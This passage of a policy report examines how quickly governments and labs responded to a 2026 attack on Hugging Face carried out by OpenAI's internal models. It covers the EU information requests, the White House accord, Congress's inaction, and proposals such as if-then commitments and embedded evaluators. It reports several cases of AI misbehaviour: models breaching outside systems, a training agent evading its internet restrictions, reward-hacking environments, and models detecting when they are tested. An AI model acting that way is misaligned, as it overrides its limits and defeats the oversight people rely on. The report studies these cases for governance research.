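| By 25 September | 74 | OpenAI announces a broader pause | Voluntary commitment |
| 29 September | 78 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary commitment |
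| 30 September | 79 | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) probe | Inquiry |
| 4 October | 83 | Trump names the head of a "Super Intelligence Force" | None (appointment) |
| 3 November | 113 | Midterm elections | None |
| 3 December | 143 | White House announces the accord's first deadlines | Voluntary commitment |
| 31 December | 171 | Deadline for internal teams and external auditors | Voluntary commitment |
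| 31 January 2027 | 202 | Target for board reviews, deadline for minimum internal standards | Voluntary commitment |

The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act were still pending on 4 December. The Commerce Department's chip rule of 16 November is binding, but it restricts who can rent computing power and does not regulate how developers test or contain models. California's reporting requirement for serious incidents was in place before the attack.

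After 144 days, the federal government had therefore still not responded. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grew to about 2.3 times their original length in that period. OpenAI and Anthropic released at least five new flagship models in the same period.

### Responses that began before the attack

Several of these responses had other causes. The draft that became the FRONTIER Act came out more than five weeks before the attack. The attack had more influence on the AI Kill Switch Act, but the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also cites the Commerce Department's awkward use of export law against Anthropic in June. EU legislators had set the 2 August date two years earlier.

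The FTC probe also started before the date in the table. Reuters reported an official's confirmation of the probe on 30 September, but according to Axios, the agency had been investigating AI companies since before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Day 79 is the date of the confirmation, so it is a poor measure of how quickly the FTC acted.

Anthropic's disclosure of breaches by its own models added pressure during the same months, as did a call in September from the heads of several developers for a slower pace. Nobody can say how much of the response the Hugging Face attack caused on its own, or how governments would react to an incident that killed people. Even so, the attack is a counterexample to the general claim that a warning shot quickly produces binding rules. Congress passed nothing in 144 days, even though the company responsible admitted its role within eight.

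### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July. It then paused research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and restored it piece by piece. By 28 July it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, according to OpenAI (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI cited the attack and early evidence that its Astra model might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks without human guidance. Astra had no part in the attack, so it would probably have faced some delay even if the attack had not happened. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a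 White House official saying that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily.

These pauses were short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown.

OpenAI also changed its internal rules within weeks to require automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system raises its most serious alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Few regulators could write a rule this specific in five weeks, and they would lack OpenAI's knowledge of its own systems. But OpenAI itself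 decided when the new safeguards were good enough to restart training.

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large run, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, the measures OpenAI took in July and August had not solved the problem.

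OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to check its own tests. Nine days later, Anthropic reported that its models had breached three outside organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August.

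Much of Anthropic's other work came before the attack. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use, including tasks that rewarded cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That effort largely overlooked tests run by other organisations, where the three breaches happened.

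Neither company is required to pause training if a similar attack happens again. Axios reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but weakened that commitment in February 2026.

### The EU's requests for information

The European Commission gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models on 2 August and used it within four weeks. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives a slightly earlier date. In one set of requests, the Commission asked about security, independent testing and how companies monitor models after release.

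The requests are legally binding, and a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation. They don't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

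The Commission did not at first name the recipients of the August requests. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents because the AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). These were probably the same requests, since the subjects match.

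*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. OpenAI used the main model only internally, which may put that model outside the Act. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved, but Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to it. The Commission's strongest legal case may therefore cover only a small part of the attack.

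Within seven weeks of the attack, the EU had the legal power to require answers to its questions, because it had begun legislating in 2021. If it had started in July 2026, it would still have been drafting a proposal.

### The White House accord

In the United States, the Senate and FTC probes can uncover evidence, but neither had led to a publicly known order or penalty by early December. Senator Hawley's probe, which Axios reported in September, is about the Hugging Face breach itself, while the FTC is looking at the whole industry.

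The White House chose a voluntary agreement. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it with Trump on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four layers of control in the text:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
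2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers what went wrong at OpenAI, and unlike much of the AI Act, it clearly applies before a model reaches the market. But the auditors report to the company's board. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) also notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

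Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. Five days later he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head the Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo. The appointment gave the companies an official to deal with but did not make the accord enforceable.

Setting the deadlines took another 60 days. CNA reports that at the 3 December meeting the companies also agreed to announce a process for introducing the controls by the end of the year. The White House said only that companies "will aim to" hold the board reviews. If every company hires its auditor by 31 December as planned, all will have one within 171 days of the attack. OpenAI had brought in METR and Redwood within 16 days.

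### Why Congress had not acted

Passing a law within 144 days would have been unusual in any year. Even the narrow Take It Down Act took 335 days. The House's election break also took up about a third of the 144 days.

The elections also gave Democrats a reason to wait. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* reports that they expected to control at least one chamber from January, when they could write a bill with fewer concessions. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, publicly called for immediate action, but leaders in both parties had shown little interest in earlier AI proposals.

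More time might not have produced a vote, because the dispute over preempting state laws was unresolved. The Trump administration wanted preemption, but Republicans in Congress were divided. One of them, Representative Kat Cammack, had predicted in March that preemption would be among the hardest issues to settle. A narrow bill such as Lieu's could avoid part of this dispute, but party leaders would still need to schedule it.

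The people with the most control over the schedule opposed quick action. Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN. The next day, Trump dismissed the developers' call for a slowdown. His opposition probably mattered more than the recess, since the White House could act while Congress was away. His administration had stopped a commercial model in three days in June, but this time it chose an accord without penalties.

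The committee leaders' resistance to a special House panel on AI matters mainly for the next Congress. In October, Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out such a panel. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that Schumer had not said whether he supported one. These disputes could delay the first hearings of 2027, but they can't explain why nothing passed in 2026.

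## Could a deliberative response arrive in time?

In the 144 days after the attack on Hugging Face, Congress passed no law in response, while AI time horizons probably more than doubled. The same calculation works for any institution. If a response takes time $R$ and horizons double every $T$, they grow during the response by a factor of

$$G = 2^{R/T}.$$

The EU's AI Act took 1,198 days from proposal to entry into force. AI time horizons doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, so they doubled 5.8 times in that time, growing about 55-fold. For a response that starts now, four months is a better guess for the doubling time $T$. At that rate, horizons would double about once in the 126 days that China's generative AI measures took from draft to entry into force. They would grow 23-fold during the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act.

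| Response | Length | Growth if $T$ is 207 days | Growth if $T$ is 4 months | Growth if $T$ is 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures, draft to force | 126 days | 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 2.7 times |
| SAFE AI Act, enactment to main measures | 18 months | 6.3 times | 23 times | 71 times |
| EU AI Act, proposal to force | 1,198 days | 55 times | about 900 times | about 11,000 times |

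Halving the doubling time $T$ squares the growth factor, so the results for slow institutions are very sensitive to $T$. A doubling time 10% shorter than 207 days would raise the AI Act's figure from 55 to 86. Shortening the four-month doubling time by 10% would barely change the figure for a 126-day response. The two largest figures in the table are extrapolations and are too unreliable to use for planning.

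An institution can also use the formula to set a deadline, since $R = T \log_2 G$. If a draft rule stays useful until horizons have grown tenfold, officials have 3.3 doubling times to finish it. That is about 13 months if $T$ is four months, and about 23 months if $T$ is 207 days.

A 55-fold increase in the time horizon does not make an AI system 55 times as dangerous. If an attack needs ten hours of skilled work, growth from one minute to 55 minutes would leave it out of reach, while a single doubling from eight hours to 16 could bring it within reach. Some attacks also need things that a longer horizon can't supply, such as laboratory equipment and dangerous materials. $G$ mainly indicates how outdated the evidence behind a measure will be when the measure takes effect.

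### Which routes fit which windows?

Four response windows, from five years to one week, cover a wide range of harms. Five years might be enough time to respond to a gradual change in employment. One year is somewhat longer than Chinese models have typically needed to catch up with American ones, and three months is a little longer than OpenAI's usual gap between flagship releases. Officials may have only a week to respond after someone finds a way around a released model's safeguards.

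In the table, a route fits "with authority" only if an existing law gives the institution the power it needs or makes the result binding.

| Route | Past durations | Five years | One year | Three months | One week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 12 months (California) to 5.3 years (EU) | Usually | Rarely | Only after a disaster | No |
| Rule with public comment | 126 days from draft to force (China's generative AI measures) to just over 4 years (average of 16 US rules) | With authority | Rarely, with authority | No | No |
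| Interim rule | 57 days (US vaccination rules) | With authority | With authority | With authority | No |
| Technical standard | 3 to 3.5 years | With authority | No | No | No |
| Code of practice | 7 to 9 months | With authority | With authority | No | No |
| Court judgment | Median of 34 months to a US federal trial | With authority | Rarely, with authority | No | No |
| Interim relief | 3 to 5 weeks (Anthropic's cases) | With authority | With authority | With authority | No |
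| Treaty | 6 months to more than 7 years | Sometimes | Rarely | No | No |
| Emergency order | 1 to 10 days | With authority | With authority | With authority | With authority |

These durations make most routes look faster than they are, because many start with a proposal or a court filing.

Even five years could be too short for a broad statute. The EU took 1,929 days, or about five years and three months, to go from proposing the AI Act to being able to enforce its duties for general-purpose models. At the same pace, a law proposed on 4 December 2026 would become enforceable in March 2032.

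Existing legal authority makes the most difference when the window is short. Within three months, the only feasible route that doesn't rely on an earlier law is a statute rushed through after a disaster. Within one week, only an emergency order is feasible, and even that could be too slow for what Bostrom called a fast takeoff. But institutions may not use the authority they have. The European Commission, for example, has been able to change the AI Act's compute threshold since August 2024 and hasn't done so.

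The routes that fit a three-month window also allow little deliberation. An agency that issues an interim rule takes comments afterwards, and an official who signs an emergency order may consult nobody outside the government. Courts deliberate more, since a judge deciding on interim relief hears both sides and gives reasons.

Legislators can do much of the deliberating in advance by debating when officials may act, what evidence they need and who reviews the decision. An official facing an emergency then only has to decide whether those conditions are met. The EU did some of this in Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission restrict or recall a model. The US export-control law that Commerce used against Fable 5 did not settle these questions for AI models.

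### Do harms arrive as fast as capabilities?

A short doubling time matters less if people are slow to adopt new capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They expect both benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment, so faster progress in the laboratory would not make harm arrive sooner by the same amount.

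"Against Predictive Optimization" lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety is one reason newer methods are adopted slowly. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in predicting sepsis before a doctor suspects it.

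Organisations also need time to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

If harm requires widespread use, $W$ is roughly the time a technology takes to spread minus the time until a usable warning. If a technology spreads over 20 years and a clear warning comes after five, 15 years remain, which is more than enough time even for the EU's legislative process.

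Narayanan and Kapoor call the slow pace of regulation a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now. They cite social media, where regulators were slow partly because harm is hard to trace to a product. A review in Jotwell adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against aggressive AI safety laws does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

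These figures count users but don't show how much people rely on the answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected to such statistics for that reason. Hours of use are also a poor measure of danger, because using AI for one consequential decision can matter more than using it for many hours to draft emails.

The reply is stronger for risks that arise inside AI companies. Their staff can use a new model as soon as it works, including to build the next one, without waiting for a hospital or factory to adopt it. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a regulator could not have seen the attack coming from adoption figures. The attack doesn't entirely refute Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that the main defences should sit with potential targets, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself.

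In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), both groups of authors agree that rapid capability gains made in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They also agree that AI able to learn and work at least as well as top human experts would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. They doubt this will happen, because they think such a system would need slow feedback from the real world. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast as before, which is a reason to watch for self-improvement, though greater spending may explain much of the acceleration.

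The three AI Futures forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI at that level. A law that became enforceable in March 2032 would come too late for the earliest date but in time for the other two. A legislature therefore can't tell from these forecasts whether a five-year process is fast enough, even if it trusts the people most worried about the speed of AI progress.

Deliberate misuse is another exception to slow adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They still oppose heavy restrictions on releases, because open-weight models tend to match frontier models within months. They favour resilience measures instead, such as securing hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

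Resilience also takes time to build, because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the US federal government is bad at this kind of policymaking. If a restriction gains six months and securing the hospitals takes two years, the restriction helps only if work on the hospitals began at least 18 months earlier. This is a good argument for starting now, but it means that slow institutions are a problem for their approach too.

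### Does waiting lead to better rules?

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. A bad statute tends to survive because companies reorganise around it and some come to benefit from it. It can also spread, as California's flammability rule for furniture did when it effectively became a national standard. People learned only later about the health harms of the flame retardants that manufacturers used to meet it.

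Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, gives two reasons to wait before regulating a new technology: it may fizzle out before it needs any rules, and regulators need evidence from real use to judge its risks. But Margan doubts that deliberate delay suits AI, because the technology may have changed again by the time the rules are ready.

A small example shows when waiting helps. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe and producing a benefit of 10, and a 20% chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of 30. Nobody can withdraw it once it has spread. Releasing it immediately has an expected value of

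$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2.$$

Suppose that a year's delay shrinks all gains and losses by a fifth but reveals whether the technology is safe. Society would then release it only if it was safe, for an expected value of $0.8 \times 8 = 6.4$. If the year revealed nothing and society released the technology anyway, the expected value would be 1.6. Delay is valuable here only because it produces information in time to prevent something irreversible.

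In this example the technology is delayed, whereas Dickinson and Frazier want lawmakers to wait while companies continue to release products, so that society learns from experience. That works well for mistakes people can correct, but if the harm is irreversible, decisive evidence may come only when the harm occurs.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study the choice between the two kinds of learning. In their economic model, a company learns about a technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass, and can never undo an expansion. The company may care less about the harms than society does, or gain more from success. A regulator does not know how quickly the company learns or exactly what it wants.

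Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the best guarantee against the worst case. The regulator caps how far the technology may expand in each period, and raises the cap faster or slower as new information arrives. When the model has a finite number of technology levels, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. They add that a speed limit allows more time for legal rules and technical safeguards, which lengthens $W$.

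A real regulator would find this policy hard to copy. The model has a single company whose scale the regulator can observe and limit, whereas frontier developers compete across borders and do much of their work in private. The regulator would also have to update the limit quickly, so the policy itself requires some of the speed that institutions are short of.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between competing countries to pause frontier AI. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier faster as the pause goes on, leaving the others less time to respond. In one worked example, both countries have reason to cooperate for the first 18.9 months. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but a limited window for cooperation is a good reason to use the early months of a pause for preparation.

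Regulators may also learn less from waiting than they hope. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that regulators often can't know in advance what an industry will learn, how quickly, or whether learning is possible at all. Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. If horizons double every four months, then by the end of a one-year study of today's best model, the frontier horizon would be eight times as long.

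Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when someone is testing them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. If they had waited for proof of that risk, they would have released the models without the extra protection.

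Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reducing uncertainty, especially about the risk that AI systems act catastrophically against their users' intentions, before imposing severe restrictions. They call this risk "speculative" because more research might show that it is zero. The AI Futures Project compares this position to that of some observers in early March 2020, who thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too uncertain to plan for because the virus had not yet spread widely outside China.

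The comparison with COVID-19 benefits from hindsight, and the AI Futures Project mentions the comet scare of 1910 as an alarm that came to nothing. But COVID-19 cases were growing exponentially in 2020, so each week spent waiting for certainty made the eventual response harder. Waiting would have the same effect with frontier AI if capability growth leads to harm, which is disputed.

### How much does existing law already cover?

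Dickinson and Frazier offer the common law, which judges develop case by case, as an alternative to new statutes. A company that keeps publishing an AI system's false statements about someone could be liable for defamation, whether or not a person wrote them. If an autonomous vehicle crashes, courts can ask whether its design was defective, whether its warnings were adequate and whether anyone was negligent. These questions don't depend on which model was involved, so the rules don't need updating when a developer releases a new one.

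Lawsuits also bring out evidence that legislators could not have had in advance. Dickinson and Frazier concede that courts can be slow but think slowness is better than locking in a mistake.

Existing regulators can sometimes act before courts do. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, where regulators could revoke a company's licence. They see Cruise's loss of its licence as a big part of why it fell behind its more cautious rival, Waymo. The sector already had agencies that understood roads and could observe the cars in use.

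Frontier AI fits this pattern less well, because some of the most serious risks have no sector regulator and may arise where outsiders cannot see them. Courts can improve the rules over many small accidents, but after a catastrophe it may be too late to improve them.

The July attack probably falls into another gap. Breaking into a company's servers was already illegal, but laws against hacking generally require intent, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. Hugging Face could presumably still sue for negligence. A lawsuit might compensate Hugging Face for the damage and make OpenAI more careful, but it would not require any developer to monitor its tests before the next incident.

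Officials have responded very quickly where existing law lets them act before a harm occurs, as in Italy's order against ChatGPT and the US order against Fable 5. But legislators did not write either law to halt dangerous AI models, so both are cases of what Bennett Moses calls poor fit.

Dickinson and Frazier partly agree with supporters of new legislation, since they accept targeted, temporary statutes for new systemic risks that the common law doesn't address. An emergency power to halt a dangerous model, with an expiry date, could meet that description.

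### Can a fast response be wrong, or a late one useful?

An order that arrives in time can still be a bad idea. Kapoor and Narayanan apply a higher standard to measures that restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies that would not be directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. The Fable 5 order did all three, at least in part. That makes the government's failure to publish its evidence more serious, though it doesn't prove the order was wrong.

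Their example of a mistaken restriction is US policy on encryption. The government once controlled exports of encryption software, opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, and proposed that officials should always be able to read private messages. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The restrictions would have done more damage if they had fully worked.

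Late measures can still do a lot of good when a harm recurs. Suppose a type of AI-enabled fraud costs $1 billion a year for ten years. A weak rule that takes effect after one year and prevents 20% of the fraud from then on would save $1.8 billion. A better rule that takes effect after five years and prevents 80% would save $4 billion, so the four extra years of work would be worthwhile.

The case for the better rule is stronger when the harm is growing. If the fraud doubled every year, 97% of the ten-year total would still lie ahead after year five. Rapid growth is usually a reason to act early, but it also means that a late law can prevent most of the damage, if the law still fits the technology and companies have not become too dependent on the harmful practice to change.

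US regulators tightened the rules on automated trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply, came too late for that crash, but they could limit later ones because the market had survived. If a harm is irreversible and occurs only once, the better rule in the fraud example would not prevent any of it by arriving even a day late.

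## What could close the gap?

An institution responds in time if it can decide on, enact and enforce a measure within W. Reformers can shorten one of those stages, provide earlier warning, or lengthen W. Some proposals could help sooner than others. Companies can admit outside evaluators within weeks, while most faster legal procedures first require a statute, which is slow to pass.

### Detecting problems earlier

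Mandatory incident reporting shortens the time between a company discovering a problem and the government learning of it. OpenAI took 10 to 40 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, so a 15-day limit, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would have saved at most 25 days. Most of the 84-day delay passed before OpenAI noticed the intrusion, so a reporting duty works best alongside a duty to monitor. Without a duty to monitor, a reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for incidents, because those that find more have to report more.

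Other areas of law already impose some reporting duties. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog points out that listed companies must disclose material cyber incidents within four business days. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so the rule now applies to it. But the rule exists to protect investors, so an incident that hurts only outsiders might not count as material.

Embedded evaluators could find problems that a company has missed or not disclosed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as third parties with ongoing, employee-like access who check a company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. It cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators in September, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

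METR has the fullest access at Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted text. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

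The best evidence that such access helps is METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that data on unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 times, the figure Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9 times. Officials who looked only at public models could easily have missed the change. However, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish saying that the study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

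The estimate is uncertain, though. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's redactions add to the doubt. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", as quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That is a fair reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator that could read it in confidence.

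Critics mostly object that embedded evaluators are too few and too dependent on the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the access already falls short of what the companies promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. The companies also choose their own evaluators and can end the arrangement. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter, as another of the AI Futures Project's readers notes, so a bank can't send them away when their findings would cost it money.

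### Deciding before the evidence arrives

If-then commitments move part of the decision to an earlier and calmer time. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must delay it until safeguards Y are in place. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example involving chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is a model's ability to give someone without relevant expertise a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person in the example has a college education, about $50,000 and six months.

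A developer whose model reaches this trigger could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice from it, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. If the developer couldn't meet both conditions, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still accept this commitment, because it requires little of developers until then. It also gives a company's security staff a target to prepare for.

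Officials or companies would still have to show that a model had reached the trigger. The most convincing experiment would test whether novices could make a real weapon with the model's help, which would be unacceptable. Researchers can set similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests instead ask the model questions that are easier than the real task, so a model can pass without being dangerous, though one that fails is probably safe. Karnofsky suggests requiring the safeguards once tests show that the capability is near, which would save time but cause some false alarms.

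Companies published the first commitments of this kind in late 2023. Anthropic's included the promise to pause that it dropped in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise had lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that April.

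Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, had already warned that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also suggested an escape clause for a developer that less careful rivals were about to overtake. Anthropic's new condition is looser, since a company can lack a significant lead even when no rival is about to overtake it.

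Anthropic is only one company, but it had more reason than most to keep its word. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says many of its employees joined because of its responsible practices. If competition can lead Anthropic to drop a promise, other developers' voluntary triggers are probably no stronger.

A trigger can also fail while it is still in force, if people dispute whether a model has reached it. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis. The LessWrong post *retroactive if then commitments* argues that a commitment written in 2020 might have required developers to pause once a model appeared deceptive, and that models have since shown such behaviour. The argument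 depends on guessing what people would have written, but developers did keep going after results that might once have alarmed them.

Regulators could enforce the triggers. Karnofsky thought the practices might be ready for regulation around September 2026, two years after he wrote. By then, the state laws still mostly relied on safety plans that companies wrote for themselves. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's SB 53, separate from its main safety policy. Even well-enforced triggers would suit some harms better than others. Karnofsky accepts that harms that build up over many small incidents may be too hard to define in advance.

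### Laws that need fewer amendments

Legislators can save time later by giving officials a power before they need it. Opponents may fear the power will outlive its purpose, and an expiry date can win some of them over. That fear is reasonable, since Congress made most of the Patriot Act's expiring provisions permanent. But an expiry date can also end useful rules. US security rules for high-risk chemical plants expired in July 2023 after one senator blocked a quick renewal, even though the House had voted overwhelmingly to extend them.

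Planned adaptive regulation makes revision part of the original rule. *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) uses "planned adaptation" for programmes that revise their rules as knowledge improves and also take steps to produce that knowledge. Its survey of US environmental, health and safety programmes found few that did both.

Scheduled reviews can help keep rules up to date, but they can also run late. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review US air-quality standards every five years. The agency revised its ozone standard in 1997, 2008 and 2015, at intervals of about 11 and seven years. Environmental groups have sued over missed deadlines, which helps but adds a court case to the process. Frontier AI rules currently lack this combination of a deadline and the authority to revise, since the European Commission can change its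 compute threshold but has no deadline for doing so, and California's officials have a deadline but can't make the change.

Legislators could also choose a trigger that goes out of date more slowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers instead of particular models. The law might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing power. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers.

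Ball and Ramakrishnan base their case largely on how outdated compute thresholds have become. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months later, although its training probably used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Regulators would have to decide whether to count the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, or the extra used when engineers restart a failed run. They would also have to decide whether to cover a small new model built on a more efficient design that a covered model discovered, and different states could answer these questions differently.

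An entity-based trigger avoids most of these questions and can cover models that a company uses only internally. US regulators have long supervised financial companies this way, partly because risky financial products change quickly. Using one for AI would save legislators some amendments but would not help them pass the first law.

The main objection is that danger doesn't always increase with spending. A small company might find a much cheaper method, and thieves who copied a model's weights would spend almost nothing on research. SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold and earned more than $500 million in the past year. This protects small companies but keeps the weaknesses of the compute threshold.

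### Could AI speed up government?

AI tools could take over much of the paperwork of rulemaking, such as sorting public comments, drafting replies and checking a new rule against existing law. This could save a lot of time, because the work after the comment period alone can take more than a year.

Even if AI did all the drafting and analysis instantly, a major US rule could still need 60 days for comments and 60 days before taking effect. White House review could add 90 days before the proposal and another 90 before the final rule. That totals 300 days, about a fifth of the average time for the 16 rules that GAO studied.

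The real saving would be much smaller, because people also spend that time disagreeing, as the EU's member states did over the AI Act. An AI tool can set out the options, but someone with authority has to choose who bears the costs and be accountable for that choice. A court might also strike down a rule if the tool had overlooked a significant objection or made up evidence.

Opponents of a rule can use the same tools. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models make it much cheaper to produce comments that look genuine, and officials would have to read or filter them.

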